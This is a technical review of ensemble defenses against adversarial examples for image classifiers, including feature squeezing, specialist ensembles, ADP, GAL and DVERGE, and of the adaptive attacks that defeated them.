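*Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) proposed detecting adversarial images by removing detail that a classifier doesn't need. One "squeezer" rounds each pixel to fewer brightness levels, and another replaces each pixel with the median of its neighborhood. The system classifies the original image and the squeezed versions, and flags the image if the predictions differ too much. The two squeezers should complement each other because rounding removes small changes to many pixels, while the median filter removes large changes to a few.

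Static tests supported this. The combined detector correctly classified 98.73% of a mixture of clean images and images altered by two kinds of attack. He et al. quote a detection accuracy of 99.74%, but Xu et al. report that figure for rounding alone, against one simple attack.

The final version of *Feature Squeezing* reports the MNIST results by attack. Rounding to pure black and white caught at least 97.9% of the successful examples from every attack that spreads its changes over the image, but only about 56% from a strong attack that concentrates them on a few pixels. A 3×3 median filter caught at least 89% of the concentrated examples, but only 11% from one of the spread-out attacks. The best pair, rounding with a 2×2 filter, caught 98.2% of all successful examples, while its two parts alone caught 90.3% and 86.8%.

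If those two parts erred independently, they would both miss 1.3% of the examples. The pair missed 1.8%, which gives a phi of about 0.05. This estimate is rough because the pair used a different alarm threshold from one of its parts. So on static attacks, the two squeezers erred almost independently.

Rounding masks the gradient because a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, so He and colleagues left rounding out of the gradient calculation. Their optimizer followed gradients through the original and the smoothed image. They then checked each candidate against the complete detector, including the rounding, and kept those that fooled the classifier without triggering the detector.

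The attack worked on every image. On MNIST, the average distortion was 4.76, compared with 3.86 against rounding alone. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.601, compared with 0.945, so the second defense seemed to make the attack easier there. The CIFAR-10 attack images also had a lower average suspicion score than the clean photographs, 0.168 against 0.225.

There are two possible reasons why the attack beat the pair of defenses with less distortion than it needed for rounding alone. He and colleagues point out in their talk slides that the attacker doesn't have to fool the strongest part completely, only keep its prediction close enough to the others. The other possible reason is that the distortion an attack reaches is only an upper limit on what was necessary, so the search against rounding alone may have missed closer images that the search against the pair found. In that case, 0.945 overstates how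 strong rounding was, and adding the second defense didn't weaken it.

Xu and colleagues replied in their final version by running the same attack on MNIST against a different classifier and a detector with a much stricter threshold (0.0029 instead of 0.3076). The attack succeeded on 68% of images when any wrong answer would do, and on 44% or 24% when the attacker had to reach a particular wrong digit. They also objected that the attack is allowed to change any pixel by any amount and often produces images that look obviously suspicious. When they limited the change to 0.3 per pixel, success fell to 1% or less.

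Diversity probably contributed little to the MNIST result. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or white, and rounding at 0.5 undoes any change that doesn't move a pixel past that threshold. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most 0.3 can therefore hardly alter the rounded image, regardless of the median filter.

Xu and colleagues also tried randomizing the rounding cutoff, which reduced the attack's success rate from 68% to 17%. Optimizing against three cutoffs at once raised it to 46.5%, though with even larger changes to the images. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) got past the joint detector with little visible distortion by making existing attacks stronger.

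### Specialists and a generalist

Abbasi and Gagné (2017), in *Robustness to Adversarial Examples through an Ensemble of Specialists*, made their ensemble diverse by training its members on different sets of classes. They noticed that networks tend to mistake adversarial images of a given class for only a few other classes. For example, they may mistake most adversarial images of cars for trucks, ships or frogs. For each of the ten classes, Abbasi and Gagné trained one specialist on the classes that account for at least 80% of these confusions and another on the remaining classes. A generalist trained on all ten classes brought the total to 21 networks and is the "+1" in the method's name, *specialists+1*.

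Exactly 11 networks can predict any given class: the generalist and one specialist from each of the ten pairs. If all 11 vote for that class, the system averages their outputs and ignores the other ten. Otherwise at least one network must be wrong, and the system averages all 21, which usually gives a low confidence. A user can then reject images whose confidence is below some threshold. The idea was that an adversarial image might fool some of the networks but would make the group disagree.

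In static tests, Abbasi and Gagné showed the ensemble adversarial images made against a separate network. The ensemble assigned a confidence below 0.5 to most of the images it misclassified. An ordinary ensemble of five generalists gave its mistakes higher confidence. The specialists also lowered the confidence on some clean images, especially on CIFAR-10.

The voting rule tells the attacker exactly which networks to fool. He and colleagues picked a wrong class y* at random for each image and added up the penalties of the networks that can vote for it:

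loss(x′) = ‖x′ − x‖² + c × Σ J(Fⱼ(x′), y*), summed over every network j whose classes include y*.

Each network that isn't yet fooled adds to the loss, so the optimizer keeps changing the image until all 11 give the wrong answer, while the first term keeps the total change small. The attacker optimizes against all the networks at once, so the attack doesn't rely on an image that fools the first network transferring to the other ten. The extra networks mostly add computation to each step, unless their gradients conflict so badly that no small change fools them all.

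The attack succeeded on every MNIST image according to the paper, or on 99% according to the talk slides by He and colleagues. All 11 networks agreed on the wrong class, with a higher average confidence than the ensemble has on clean images (99.97%). The average distortion was 3.87, compared with 3.65 for a similarly confident attack on a single network, so 20 additional networks raised the distortion needed by 6%. CIFAR-10 was not a useful test because the networks were too inaccurate even on clean images.

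An earlier preprint by He and colleagues reported an increase of 81%, with an average distortion of 2.50 for an attack that didn't have to reach such high confidence. The percentage fits a baseline of 1.38, their figure for an undefended network when any wrong answer would do. If that was the baseline, the preprint compared a harder goal with an easier one. The published version requires a particular wrong answer and high confidence in both cases, which seems fairer. *Adaptive and Diverse Techniques for Generating Adversarial Examples* (He, 2018) keeps the 6% figure.

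The specialists didn't help most where they were supposed to. The average distortion was only 3.06 for the 33 attacks aimed at a class commonly confused with the original class.

*Toward Adversarial Robustness by Diversity in an Ensemble* (2020) still argues that confident white-box attacks on specialist ensembles are hard to generate, because one image has to make every specialist predict the wrong class at the same time. The attacker does have to do this, but attacks using the summed loss had already done it on MNIST with little extra distortion.

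### Three unrelated detectors

The members of the first two combinations were designed to work together. For the third, He and colleagues took three detectors that different groups had proposed separately:

- Gong and colleagues train a second network to tell clean images from adversarial ones.
- Metzen and colleagues do much the same, but their detector reads the classifier's inner layers instead of the image.
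- Feinman and colleagues estimate how typical an image's representation in the classifier's last hidden layer is, and flag unusual ones.

The three detectors take different inputs, and one uses a different method from the other two. The combined system rejected an image if any of them flagged it. No earlier static test had covered this trio, and its members were already known to be weak. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, found that the detector from Gong and colleagues caught 98% of static attacks on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 it could catch 70% only by also flagging 40% of clean images. An adaptive attack beat the detector on every MNIST image, with about 10% more distortion than was needed to fool the classifier alone.

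To attack the trio, He and colleagues reused a construction from Carlini and Wagner. They treated the classifier and the detectors as one larger classifier with an additional class, "adversarial". Let D(x) be the highest alarm score from the three detectors, where a positive score means an alarm. The score of the additional class is

(D(x) + 1) × the classifier's highest class score.

If any detector flags the image, D(x) is positive and the larger classifier outputs the additional class, "adversarial"; otherwise it outputs the original classifier's answer. The attacker can therefore run the ordinary attack on the larger classifier, looking for an image that it puts in a wrong class other than "adversarial". Because D(x) is the maximum of the detectors' scores, the optimizer works to lower the highest score until another detector's score becomes the highest, then works on that one.

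The attack again succeeded every time. The average distortion rose by about 60%, from 0.11 without detectors to 0.18 with all three. A distortion of 0.18 spread evenly over the image would change each color value by less than one step on the usual 256-level scale.

He and colleagues suspected that transfer made the attacker's job easier. To check, they built attacks against each detector separately and showed the resulting images to the other two:

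| Attack built against | Fools Gong's detector | Fools Metzen's detector | Fools Feinman's detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gong's detector** | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| **Metzen's detector** | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| **Feinman's detector** | 21% | 18% | 100% |

Nearly every image that evades one of the first two detectors also evades Feinman's, while images built against Feinman's detector rarely evade the others. Feinman's detector therefore adds very little protection against an attacker who has already prepared for one of the other two. The difference between 43% and 51% may be due to chance, since there were at most 100 images.

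Gong's and Metzen's detectors seem to complement each other. Adding Metzen's detector stops 57% of the images built against Gong's, and adding Gong's stops 49% of the images built against Metzen's. A defender who tested only transfer would have some reason to deploy both.

The table also gives an upper bound on how often an attack built against one detector could beat all three. An image built against Metzen's detector beats Gong's 51% of the time, so it can beat all three at most 51% of the time. The limits are 43% for attacks built against Gong's detector and 18% for those built against Feinman's. The joint attack succeeded 100% of the time, so low transfer protected the trio only from attackers who prepared for one detector and reused the image unchanged.

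So transfer can't fully explain why the trio failed. In their preprint, He and colleagues wrote that images that fool one detector often fool the others, and gave this as the reason combining them didn't help much, but in the published version they called it only one possible reason. As in Case X, the joint search found inputs that searches against a single member often missed. Later researchers nevertheless made low transfer a design target for ensembles of image classifiers.

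### How much the combinations helped

All three combinations made the attacker change the image more than an undefended classifier did:

| Combination | Data set | No defense | Strongest part alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.601 |
| Specialists+1 | MNIST | 3.65 | not reported | 3.87 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | not reported | 0.18 |

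(The rows use different networks and attack goals, so only figures in the same row are comparable.)

Feature squeezing roughly tripled the distortion on both data sets, though rounding alone accounts for most of the increase on MNIST. Carlini and Wagner had found that Gong's detector alone raised the distortion by less than 5% on CIFAR-10, so the three detectors together did better than at least that one. He and colleagues say that fooling all three took little more distortion than fooling the strongest one, but they don't give figures for each detector.

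The extra distortion may matter if a person will look at the image, although the CIFAR-10 changes were too small to see. An attacker can accept much larger changes if nobody will look. The distortion rose by only a modest factor, as with the two detectors that use perpendicular features.

The attacks tested the reasoning behind diversity, that an attacker can't easily beat defenses with different weaknesses all at once. That reasoning failed for two combinations whose designers had chosen the parts to complement each other, and for one whose parts merely worked differently. He and colleagues computed no Q-statistic or other measure of test-set diversity, and three combinations would be too few to show whether such a measure predicts joint evasion.

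This doesn't prove that every combination will fail, and He and colleagues allow that future work may find an effective one. Meng, Su and colleagues answer them directly in *Ensembles of Many Diverse Weak Defenses can be Strong*, reporting that they built effective ensembles from weak defenses. None of the members attacked in 2017 had been trained to respond to an attack differently from the others. Designers of later ensembles tried training members to differ in this way.

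## Image classifiers trained to disagree

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, trained several image classifiers together and rewarded them for disagreeing, a method they called *adaptive diversity promoting* (ADP). Their work is an unusually direct test of measured diversity because they defined a diversity score, trained networks to raise it, measured it on test images, and released the networks for anyone to attack.

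### Diversity as a volume

An ADP ensemble averages the probabilities that its K networks assign to each of L classes. Older diversity measures compare the networks' errors, but Pang and colleagues thought this unsuitable for modern networks, which make few errors on their training images. Training such networks to err on different images would mostly increase their errors.

They looked instead at the probabilities that the members give to the wrong classes. A network that correctly recognizes a dog still has a second and third choice. They reasoned that if the networks have different second choices, an attack that pushes one network towards "cat" is less likely to push the others there too.

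To compute the score for an image, take each member's probabilities for the L − 1 wrong classes and scale this list to length 1. The K lists become the columns of a matrix M, and the diversity is

ED = det(MᵀM).

This determinant is the squared volume of the box that the K columns span. It is 0 if two members have the same list, and 1 if all the lists are perpendicular. Since probabilities can't be negative, two lists are perpendicular only if no wrong class gets probability from both members.

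For two members, the determinant is 1 minus the squared cosine of the angle between their lists. Suppose Member 1 sees a dog and gives 0.7 to dog, 0.2 to cat, 0.1 to truck and 0 to ship. Here are three possible versions of Member 2:

| Dog | Cat | Truck | Ship | Cosine | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |

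Both members are right in all three cases, so the Q-statistic and the disagreement rate don't distinguish between the cases. These older statistics count mistakes the members have made, while ADP's score describes the mistakes they seem closest to making.

### The training loss

For an image with the correct label y, ADP minimizes

loss = Σ −log Fₖ(y) − α × H(F) − β × log(ED).

The sum over the members is the ordinary training loss, where Fₖ(y) is the probability that member k gives to the correct class. H(F) is the entropy of the averaged prediction F, and this entropy is larger when the probability is more spread out. The weights α and β set how much the entropy and the diversity count.

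Pang and colleagues proved that without the entropy term, the diversity term has no effect on the best solution. The scaling to length 1 removes all information about how much probability the wrong classes get, so the networks could put practically all their probability on the correct class and still have perfectly diverse second choices. The entropy term makes them keep some probability on the wrong classes, and the diversity term then divides those classes among them.

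With three networks and ten classes, the best solution divides the nine wrong classes among the networks, three to each. The division can change from image to image, which is why the method is called "adaptive". A network's alternatives might be car, frog and ship for one photograph of a dog, and plane, truck and cat for another.

Pang and colleagues also derived the probability p that the best solution gives to the correct class:

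1/p = (α/K) × log(p(L − 1)/(1 − p)).

The main experiments used α = 2, which for three networks and ten classes gives p ≈ 0.59. A perfectly trained ensemble would be only 59% confident about every training image, and each network would put about 14% on each of its three alternatives. This is a big change to a classifier even without a reward for diversity, so the ensembles trained with the entropy term alone are an important comparison.

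### Accuracy under the first attacks

Each ensemble had three ResNet-20 networks, a small standard design with 20 layers. On clean CIFAR-10 images, ADP raised the individual networks' average error from 8.5% to 9.5% but lowered the ensemble's error from 6.78% to 6.56%. The networks had become more complementary in the ordinary sense that combining them corrected more of their individual errors.

The attacker had white-box access and could change each pixel value by at most ε, on a scale from 0 to 1. An ε of 0.01 is about two and a half steps on the usual 256-level scale. One of the seven attacks was *projected gradient descent* (PGD), which starts at a random point within the limit, repeatedly steps in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss, and moves any pixel that exceeds the limit back to it. These are the accuracies that remained under PGD, including results for CIFAR-100,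 a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes:

| Data set | ε | Ordinary ensemble | Entropy term only | Full ADP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 50.7% | 73.4% | 82.8% |
| MNIST | 0.15 | 6.3% | 36.2% | 41.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 23.4% | 43.2% | 48.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 6.6% | 26.8% | 30.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.005 | 26.6% | not reported | 32.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 11.7% | not reported | 18.3% |

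ADP also beat the ordinary ensemble against the other six attacks. Pang and colleagues built attack images against one member, tested them on the others, and found that ADP made the images much less likely to transfer.

The entropy term alone produced between 71% and 86% of the gain on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which is a reason not to credit the determinant with the whole improvement. Diversity may still have mattered, because the entropy term alone also raised the diversity score far above that of an ordinary ensemble.

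The results for five networks follow the same pattern. At ε = 0.01 on CIFAR-10, going from three networks to five raised the ordinary ensemble's accuracy from 23.4% to 37.4%, but lowered ADP's from 48.4% to 44.2%. ADP's accuracy may have fallen because the same α has a weaker effect when spread over five networks. The formula then gives p ≈ 0.75, so the networks can be more confident.

### The same networks under a stronger attack

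*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined thirteen published defenses and substantially reduced the accuracy of all of them. Most of the designers had already tried adaptive attacks, but not thoroughly enough. For ADP, Tramèr and colleagues attacked the trained CIFAR-10 networks that Pang and colleagues had released.

Several things in the original results had made them suspicious. Three of the seven attacks were nearly the same, so if one failed, the others probably would too. ADP also seemed to do better than *adversarial training*, in which the developer adds attack images with their correct labels to the training data. This is unlikely for a method that never trains on an attack. (They compared ADP's 30.4% under PGD with 27.8% for adversarial training, but the 27.8% comes from a different attack. Under PGD, adversarial training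 scored 32.8%, slightly ahead of ADP.) Finally, PGD was often less effective than an otherwise identical attack that starts from the original image instead of a random point.

They concluded that the attacks had stopped too early. PGD had taken only ten steps of ε/10 each. Each pixel may change by up to ε in either direction, a range of 2ε, but ten such steps can move it by at most ε. An attack that starts from the original image reaches the limit only if all ten steps go the same way. One that starts at a random point often can't reach the limit on the side it needs, which may be why the random start hurt the attack.

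Tramèr and colleagues then strengthened the attack one change at a time, always at ε = 0.01:

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| PGD as in the original evaluation | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| Repeated attempts with that attack | 0% |

The different attack, Brendel and Bethge's, starts with a heavily altered image that the ensemble already gets wrong, then moves along the boundary between right and wrong answers towards the original. The attacker only had to run well-known attacks for long enough, without designing a loss function for ADP or dealing with the determinant.

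The ordinary ensemble's 23.4% came from the weak attack, so comparing it with the 26% in the second row doesn't show whether larger steps erased ADP's advantage. A stronger attack would presumably lower the 23.4% too, but Tramèr and colleagues report no such test. They do show that ADP had no advantage left at ε = 0.01, because its accuracy fell to 0% and no ensemble can do worse. ADP might still help a little against smaller changes.

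### Error-correcting codes and mixed precision

Tramèr and colleagues attacked two other ensembles whose designers had found different ways to make the members differ.

Verma and Swami (2019) gave each member a different task. Every class gets a codeword, a string of zeros and ones, and each output of the ensemble learns to predict one digit. One output might separate cats, ships and frogs from the other classes, while another separates cats and trucks from the rest. The system picks the class whose codeword is closest to the outputs. If the codewords differ in many digits, a few wrong digits don't change the answer, so an attacker has to flip several outputs with the same image.

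Verma and Swami reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 57% at ε = 0.031 and nearly 40% at ε = 0.5. The second figure can't be right, because at ε = 0.5 an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform gray, and no classifier can then beat 10% on ten equally common classes. Tramèr and colleagues took the result as a sign of gradient masking and found the cause in the code, where the attack's loss passed through a chain of functions, including two logarithms, that made the gradients numerically unstable.

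The attackers removed the unnecessary functions and used a loss that compares the classes' scores directly, which reduced accuracy to below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes in turn, repeated each attempt five times from different starting points, and counted the attack as successful if it succeeded at any point. This reduced accuracy to under 5% at the same ε of 0.031.

EMPIR, by Sen and colleagues (2020), takes a majority vote of three networks that store numbers at different precisions. One uses full precision, one uses 4-bit weights and 2-bit activations, and one uses 2 bits for both. Sen and colleagues reported 13.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.1 after 40 steps of PGD. Tramèr and colleagues ran 100 steps of PGD on the average of the three networks' probabilities, which reduced accuracy to 1.5% at ε = 0.031, a much smaller change to the image. This simple attack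 was enough, although they had expected to need a loss better matched to the vote. An attacker only has to make two networks agree on a wrong class, but PGD on the average also optimizes against the third.

In all three cases, the attack was an ordinary optimization against the combined output. Attacking the codes took the most work, most of which went into repairing the gradients.

### Attackers who see only the answers

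Assuming white-box access is generous to the attacker, and ADP might still have been useful against attackers who have to rely on transfer. Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) tested it for this reason in *Beware the Black-Box*. They argued that if training for diversity reduces transfer, attacks built on a substitute model should fail.

They retrained ADP with three larger networks (ResNet-56) and compared it with a single undefended ResNet-56. ADP was slightly more accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images (94.3% against 92.8%). They then tried two kinds of attacker, both of which train a substitute network on the training images and transfer attacks from it. The static attacker uses the original labels, while the adaptive attacker uses labels obtained by querying the target, so that the substitute imitates the target more closely.

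The table shows the accuracy that remained under PGD and under MIM, a variant that adds momentum to the steps:

| Attacker | Attack on the substitute | Single network | ADP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | PGD | 45.5% | 48.5% |
| Static | MIM | 38.4% | 38.5% |
| Adaptive | PGD | 37.4% | 22.6% |
| Adaptive | MIM | 25.9% | 14.7% |

Mahmood and colleagues used twelve attacks. ADP did better than the single network on all twelve against the static attacker, by 0.1 to 4.4 percentage points, but worse on ten of them against the adaptive attacker, by up to 17 points. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale images of clothing, the results were mixed and on average close to those of an undefended network.

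They had no good explanation for why ADP did worse than nothing on CIFAR-10. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the diversity term, because the baseline was one network and not an ordinary ensemble of three. Still, a developer who ran only the static test would have seen a small, consistent benefit, which disappeared once the attacker could query the ensemble. ADP was designed to stop attacks from transferring between its own members, but that doesn't necessarily stop attacks from transferring to the ensemble from a substitute trained to copy it.

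Mahmood and colleagues also tested the error-correcting codes against adaptive attackers with different shares of the training images. On CIFAR-10, when the attacker used MIM and any wrong answer counted as a success, the codes did 3 to 18 points worse than the single network against attackers with at least a quarter of the images. They did 14 points better against an attacker with only 1%. On Fashion-MNIST, the codes did about 7 points better on average.

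One ensemble did do well. Buffer zones, an earlier defense by some of the same researchers, gives each of eight networks a differently transformed copy of the image and rejects the image unless all eight agree. Against the adaptive attacker with MIM, it raised the defense's success rate from 25.9% to 92.6% but lowered accuracy on clean images by 17 points. Its networks differ, but it also has a much stricter voting rule, the attacker doesn't know the transformations, and rejected images give the attacker no label to train the substitute on. It is hard to say how much of the gain would remain if the attacker knew the transformations.

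### Adversarial training and later versions

Pang and colleagues also combined ADP with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.02, adversarial training with PGD images gave the following accuracies with and without ADP (BIM is the attack that works like PGD but starts from the original image):

| Attack | Adversarial training | With ADP added |
|---|---|---|
| BIM | 27.8% | 34.0% |
| PGD | 32.8% | 36.2% |
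| MIM | 32.7% | 38.8% |

ADP added 24 points under PGD to an ordinary ensemble, but only 3.4 to an adversarially trained one. Tramèr and colleagues didn't report an attack on the combined version, so their 0% doesn't apply to it. Adversarial training probably gives the combined version some real robustness. It is less clear whether ADP contributes anything, because a 3.4-point gain is small compared with the error later found in the first evaluation. Tramèr and colleagues also found that many defenses combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone. If the attack that generates the training images is too weak to expose the defense's real failures, the networks don't learn to resist them.

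*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification* (Dong and colleagues, 2020), which Pang and Zhu, two of ADP's designers, co-wrote, is a broader comparison that includes ADP. It names adversarial training as one of the most effective defenses. According to Mahmood and colleagues, the paper's white-box results for ADP agree with those of Tramèr and colleagues.

The latest direct attack on ensembles of this kind seems to be *MORA* (2022), which tested ADP and several successors. The attack reduced most of them to 0% accuracy or close to it on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.02. More recent work treats ADP mainly as a component or a predecessor. *Learning from Peers* (2025) lists it among the methods that led to current ensemble training. *Two is Better than One* (2025) trains compact CIFAR-10 ensembles with one of four diversity losses, including ADP's. The choice of loss changes each accuracy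 by at most 2.3 points, and ADP's loss gives the lowest accuracy in nearly every comparison.

### Weak attacks or shared weaknesses

Two things could explain what happened to ADP. The first attacks may have been too weak, and the ensemble never had the robustness that Pang and colleagues measured. Or having different second choices on clean images may not give networks different weaknesses. Both explanations can be true, but the evidence for them differs in quality.

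The earlier attacks were almost certainly too weak. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the same networks that Pang and colleagues had trained, so the diversity score stayed the same while the measured accuracy fell from 48.4% to 0%. Larger steps alone removed almost half of that accuracy.

There is also a good theoretical reason to doubt that the score separates weaknesses. ADP computes the determinant from the networks' outputs on unmodified training images, and the loss doesn't control how those outputs change when an attacker changes the image. Suppose two networks give these scores to a dog, before converting them to probabilities:

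| | Dog | Cat | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Network 1** | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| **Network 2** | 3 | 0 | 2 |

Given an image of a dog, Network 1 ranks cat second and Network 2 ranks truck second, so their diversity is 0.93 out of a possible 1. But if a change to the image raises the cat score by 1.5 in Network 1 and by 3.5 in Network 2, both will classify the dog as a cat. Later designers tried to prevent this by training directly on the networks' gradients or on images made to attack them.

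However, an accuracy of 0% doesn't prove that ADP's members shared their weaknesses. The ensemble averages probabilities, so an attacker doesn't have to fool every member. If two networks give a picture of a dog 0.5 for dog and 0.4 for cat, and a third gives it 0.05 for dog and 0.9 for cat, the average is 0.35 for dog and 0.57 for cat. The ensemble is wrong although two of its three members are right. *MORA* reports such cases in real ensembles. ADP may therefore have made its members' weaknesses somewhat different while leaving the average easy to beat. To find out, someone would have to count how many members each successful image fools, and run the same strong attack on an ordinary ensemble for comparison.

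*MORA* also suggests why diversity and weak evaluations might go together. If the members' gradients point in different directions, they can partly cancel when an attack adds them up, and the attack can stall. *MORA*'s own attack avoids this by reweighting the members during the search. On this account, training for diversity did have an effect, but much of it was gradient masking. That probably doesn't fully explain the ADP result. Tramèr and colleagues saw nothing in ADP's loss that should mask gradients, and ordinary PGD with more and larger steps removed most of its measured robustness.

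A more promising approach is to measure diversity with attacks from the start. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) counts how many different attack images it takes to fool a given share of a pool of models. If one image is enough to fool most of the pool, the models have a common weakness, however different they look on clean data. The paper tests this measure on three pools of MNIST classifiers. The networks in the first pool differed only in their random starting weights. Those in the second also differed in how they were trained, and those in the third also differed in architecture. The third pool took the most attack images to fool, and this remained true as ε grew.

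So networks can differ in their weaknesses, at least on MNIST. In another test, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained 20 varied networks further on labels from a single teacher network. Far fewer attack images were then enough to fool 85% of the pool, although each network on its own was about as easy to attack as before. The number of images found is only an upper bound on the number needed, because finding the smallest set is too hard. If the attack is too weak to find images that fool many networks at once, the pool will look more diverse than it is.

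## Image classifiers that share few attacks

ADP compares its members' second choices on clean images, but an attacker can change those choices. A more direct approach is to measure how often an attack built against one member also works on the others, and to train the members so that it rarely does. This is the best case for diversity so far because it measures diversity on attacks. Three training methods do this, and all of them make ensembles much harder to attack from outside.

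### Why attacks transfer

A small change δ to an image raises a network's loss by about δ · g, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. An attacker who can move the image a distance ε therefore does best against Network F by following F's gradient. The same move raises Network G's loss by about ε × |g_G| × cos θ, where g_G is G's gradient and θ is the angle between the two networks' gradients. The attack on F is therefore also close to the best attack on G if the gradients point the same way, but it hardly changes G's loss if they are perpendicular.

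Networks trained separately often have similar gradients because they learned similar things. *DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) builds on a 2019 explanation by Ilyas and colleagues. Photographs contain *non-robust features*, patterns that predict the label well but mean nothing to a person. A tiny change to the pixels can reverse these patterns. Networks trained on the same images tend to pick up the same non-robust features. This fits the 2026 experiment in which 20 varied networks became much easier to fool with the same few images after learning from a single teacher.

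Since Demontis and colleagues analyzed transfer in 2019, a low cosine between two networks' gradients has become a common sign that attacks won't transfer between them. *TRS* (2021) shows that a low cosine isn't enough. A gradient describes a network's behavior only very close to an image, so two networks can have perpendicular gradients there but nearly the same boundary a little farther away. The networks must also be *smooth*, meaning that moving the image a distance d changes the gradient by at most βd, for some small β.

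With smoothness, *TRS* can bound transfer from both sides. The lower bound has roughly the form C − k√(1 − S), where S is the lowest cosine between the gradients. If the gradients are similar everywhere, an attack that works on one network must therefore often work on the other. For an attack that aims at a particular wrong class, the upper bound is

P(transfer) ≤ (ξ₁ + ξ₂) / (ℓ − εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε²).

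Here ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the networks' average losses on clean images, and ℓ is the smallest loss that either network gives the attacker's target class on a clean image. B is the length of the longest gradient, and S is now the highest cosine. The bound holds only if the denominator is positive.

Different gradients lower the bound, but only if the networks are smooth enough, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Let both average losses be 0.05, ℓ = 3 and εB = 1. If βε² is 0.1, the bound is 11% for identical gradients and 8% for perpendicular ones. If βε² is 0.8, the bounds are 50% and 20%. If βε² is 1.3, there is no bound even for perpendicular gradients.

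### Pushing the gradients apart

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, trained networks to have different gradients. They wanted to reduce the largest cosine between any two members' gradients, but a maximum is awkward to minimize, so they replaced it with a smooth approximation, the *gradient alignment loss* (GAL):

GAL = log Σ exp(cos(gₐ, g_b)), summed over all pairs of members a and b.

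The training loss is the members' average classification loss plus 0.5 × GAL.

The tests covered only attackers without access to the ensemble's parameters. The attacker knew the architecture and the training images, trained a *surrogate* ensemble of five networks, and used attacks built on the surrogate against the original ensemble. For five ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10, the lowest accuracy across five attacks rose from 8.6% to 50.0% when each pixel could change by up to 0.03, and from 3.2% to 11.7% at 0.09. Accuracy on clean images fell from 88.9% to 84.0%.

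When Yang and colleagues trained three networks this way, more than 80% of the attacks still transferred between the first and the second. The formula may be part of the reason, because its approximation lets one very different network make up for two similar ones, although an attacker may need to fool only those two. Three perpendicular gradients give a GAL of log 3, or 1.10. GAL is also 1.10 when two gradients have a cosine of 0.8 with each other and the third points away from both, with a cosine of −0.95 with each.

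### Training on each other's weaknesses

Yang and colleagues looked for the features that make each network vulnerable. Their method, DVERGE, takes two random training images, say a ship x and a dog xₛ, and solves

x′ = the image z that minimizes ‖fⱼ(z) − fⱼ(x)‖², with every pixel of z within ε of xₛ.

Here fⱼ is the output of one of Network j's hidden layers. The result looks like the dog to a person but like the ship to Network j. If Network i also takes it for a ship, the two networks share a weakness. DVERGE therefore trains Network i to give the right answer on the images built from every other network:

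lossᵢ = Σ (classification loss of Network i on x′ⱼ with the label "dog"), summed over all j ≠ i.

*Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (2023) gives the original objective as an ordinary classification loss plus this sum, and notes that DVERGE uses only the sum in practice. The ordinary loss is hardly needed because x′ is so close to the clean dog image that a model learning to classify x′ also learns to classify the clean image.

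Adversarial training trains a network on attacks against itself, so the network has to stop using non-robust features. With DVERGE, a network can keep using them as long as the other networks use different ones, so it should lose less accuracy on clean images.

Yang and colleagues compared ensembles of three ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10. In the black-box test, they made 30 attack versions of each image from ordinary surrogate ensembles, and counted the target as accurate only if it got all 30 right. They also ran a harder test in which the attacker trained the surrogates with the defender's own method. The table shows the remaining accuracy:

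| Training | Clean | Black-box, 0.03 | Black-box with same method, 0.03 | White-box, 0.01 | White-box, 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9% | 0% | not reported | 1.1% | 0% |
| ADP | 92.8% | 0% | 1.4% | 9.3% | 0% |
| GAL | 88.3% | 39.8% | 13.8% | 9.3% | 0% |
| DVERGE | 91.3% | 51.0% | 23.8% | 37.4% | 2.2% |
| Adversarial training | 77.2% | 73.2% | not reported | 69.1% | 48.2% |

At a perturbation size of 0.03, only 3% to 6% of the attacks that beat one member of a DVERGE ensemble also beat another, compared with 60% to 70% for ADP. Against attackers with ordinary surrogates, DVERGE raised accuracy from 0% to 51% and lowered accuracy on clean images by less than three points. DVERGE is a good option for someone who can keep a model secret and can't accept the accuracy that adversarial training loses on clean images.

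But at the same 0.03, a white-box attack on the whole DVERGE ensemble reduced its accuracy to 2.2%. An evaluator who saw only the transfer rates would have expected much higher accuracy. As with ADP, the result doesn't show how many members each attack fooled.

Ensembles with lower transfer also weren't always stronger. DVERGE normally picks the hidden layer at random. When Yang and colleagues used only deep layers, attacks transferred less than with shallow ones, but the ensemble was weaker. With the last block of layers, it kept 32.8% accuracy in the black-box test and 31.0% in the white-box test at 0.01, compared with 50.7% and 39.3% with the first block. They attribute this to the members being harder to attack individually after training on shallow layers.

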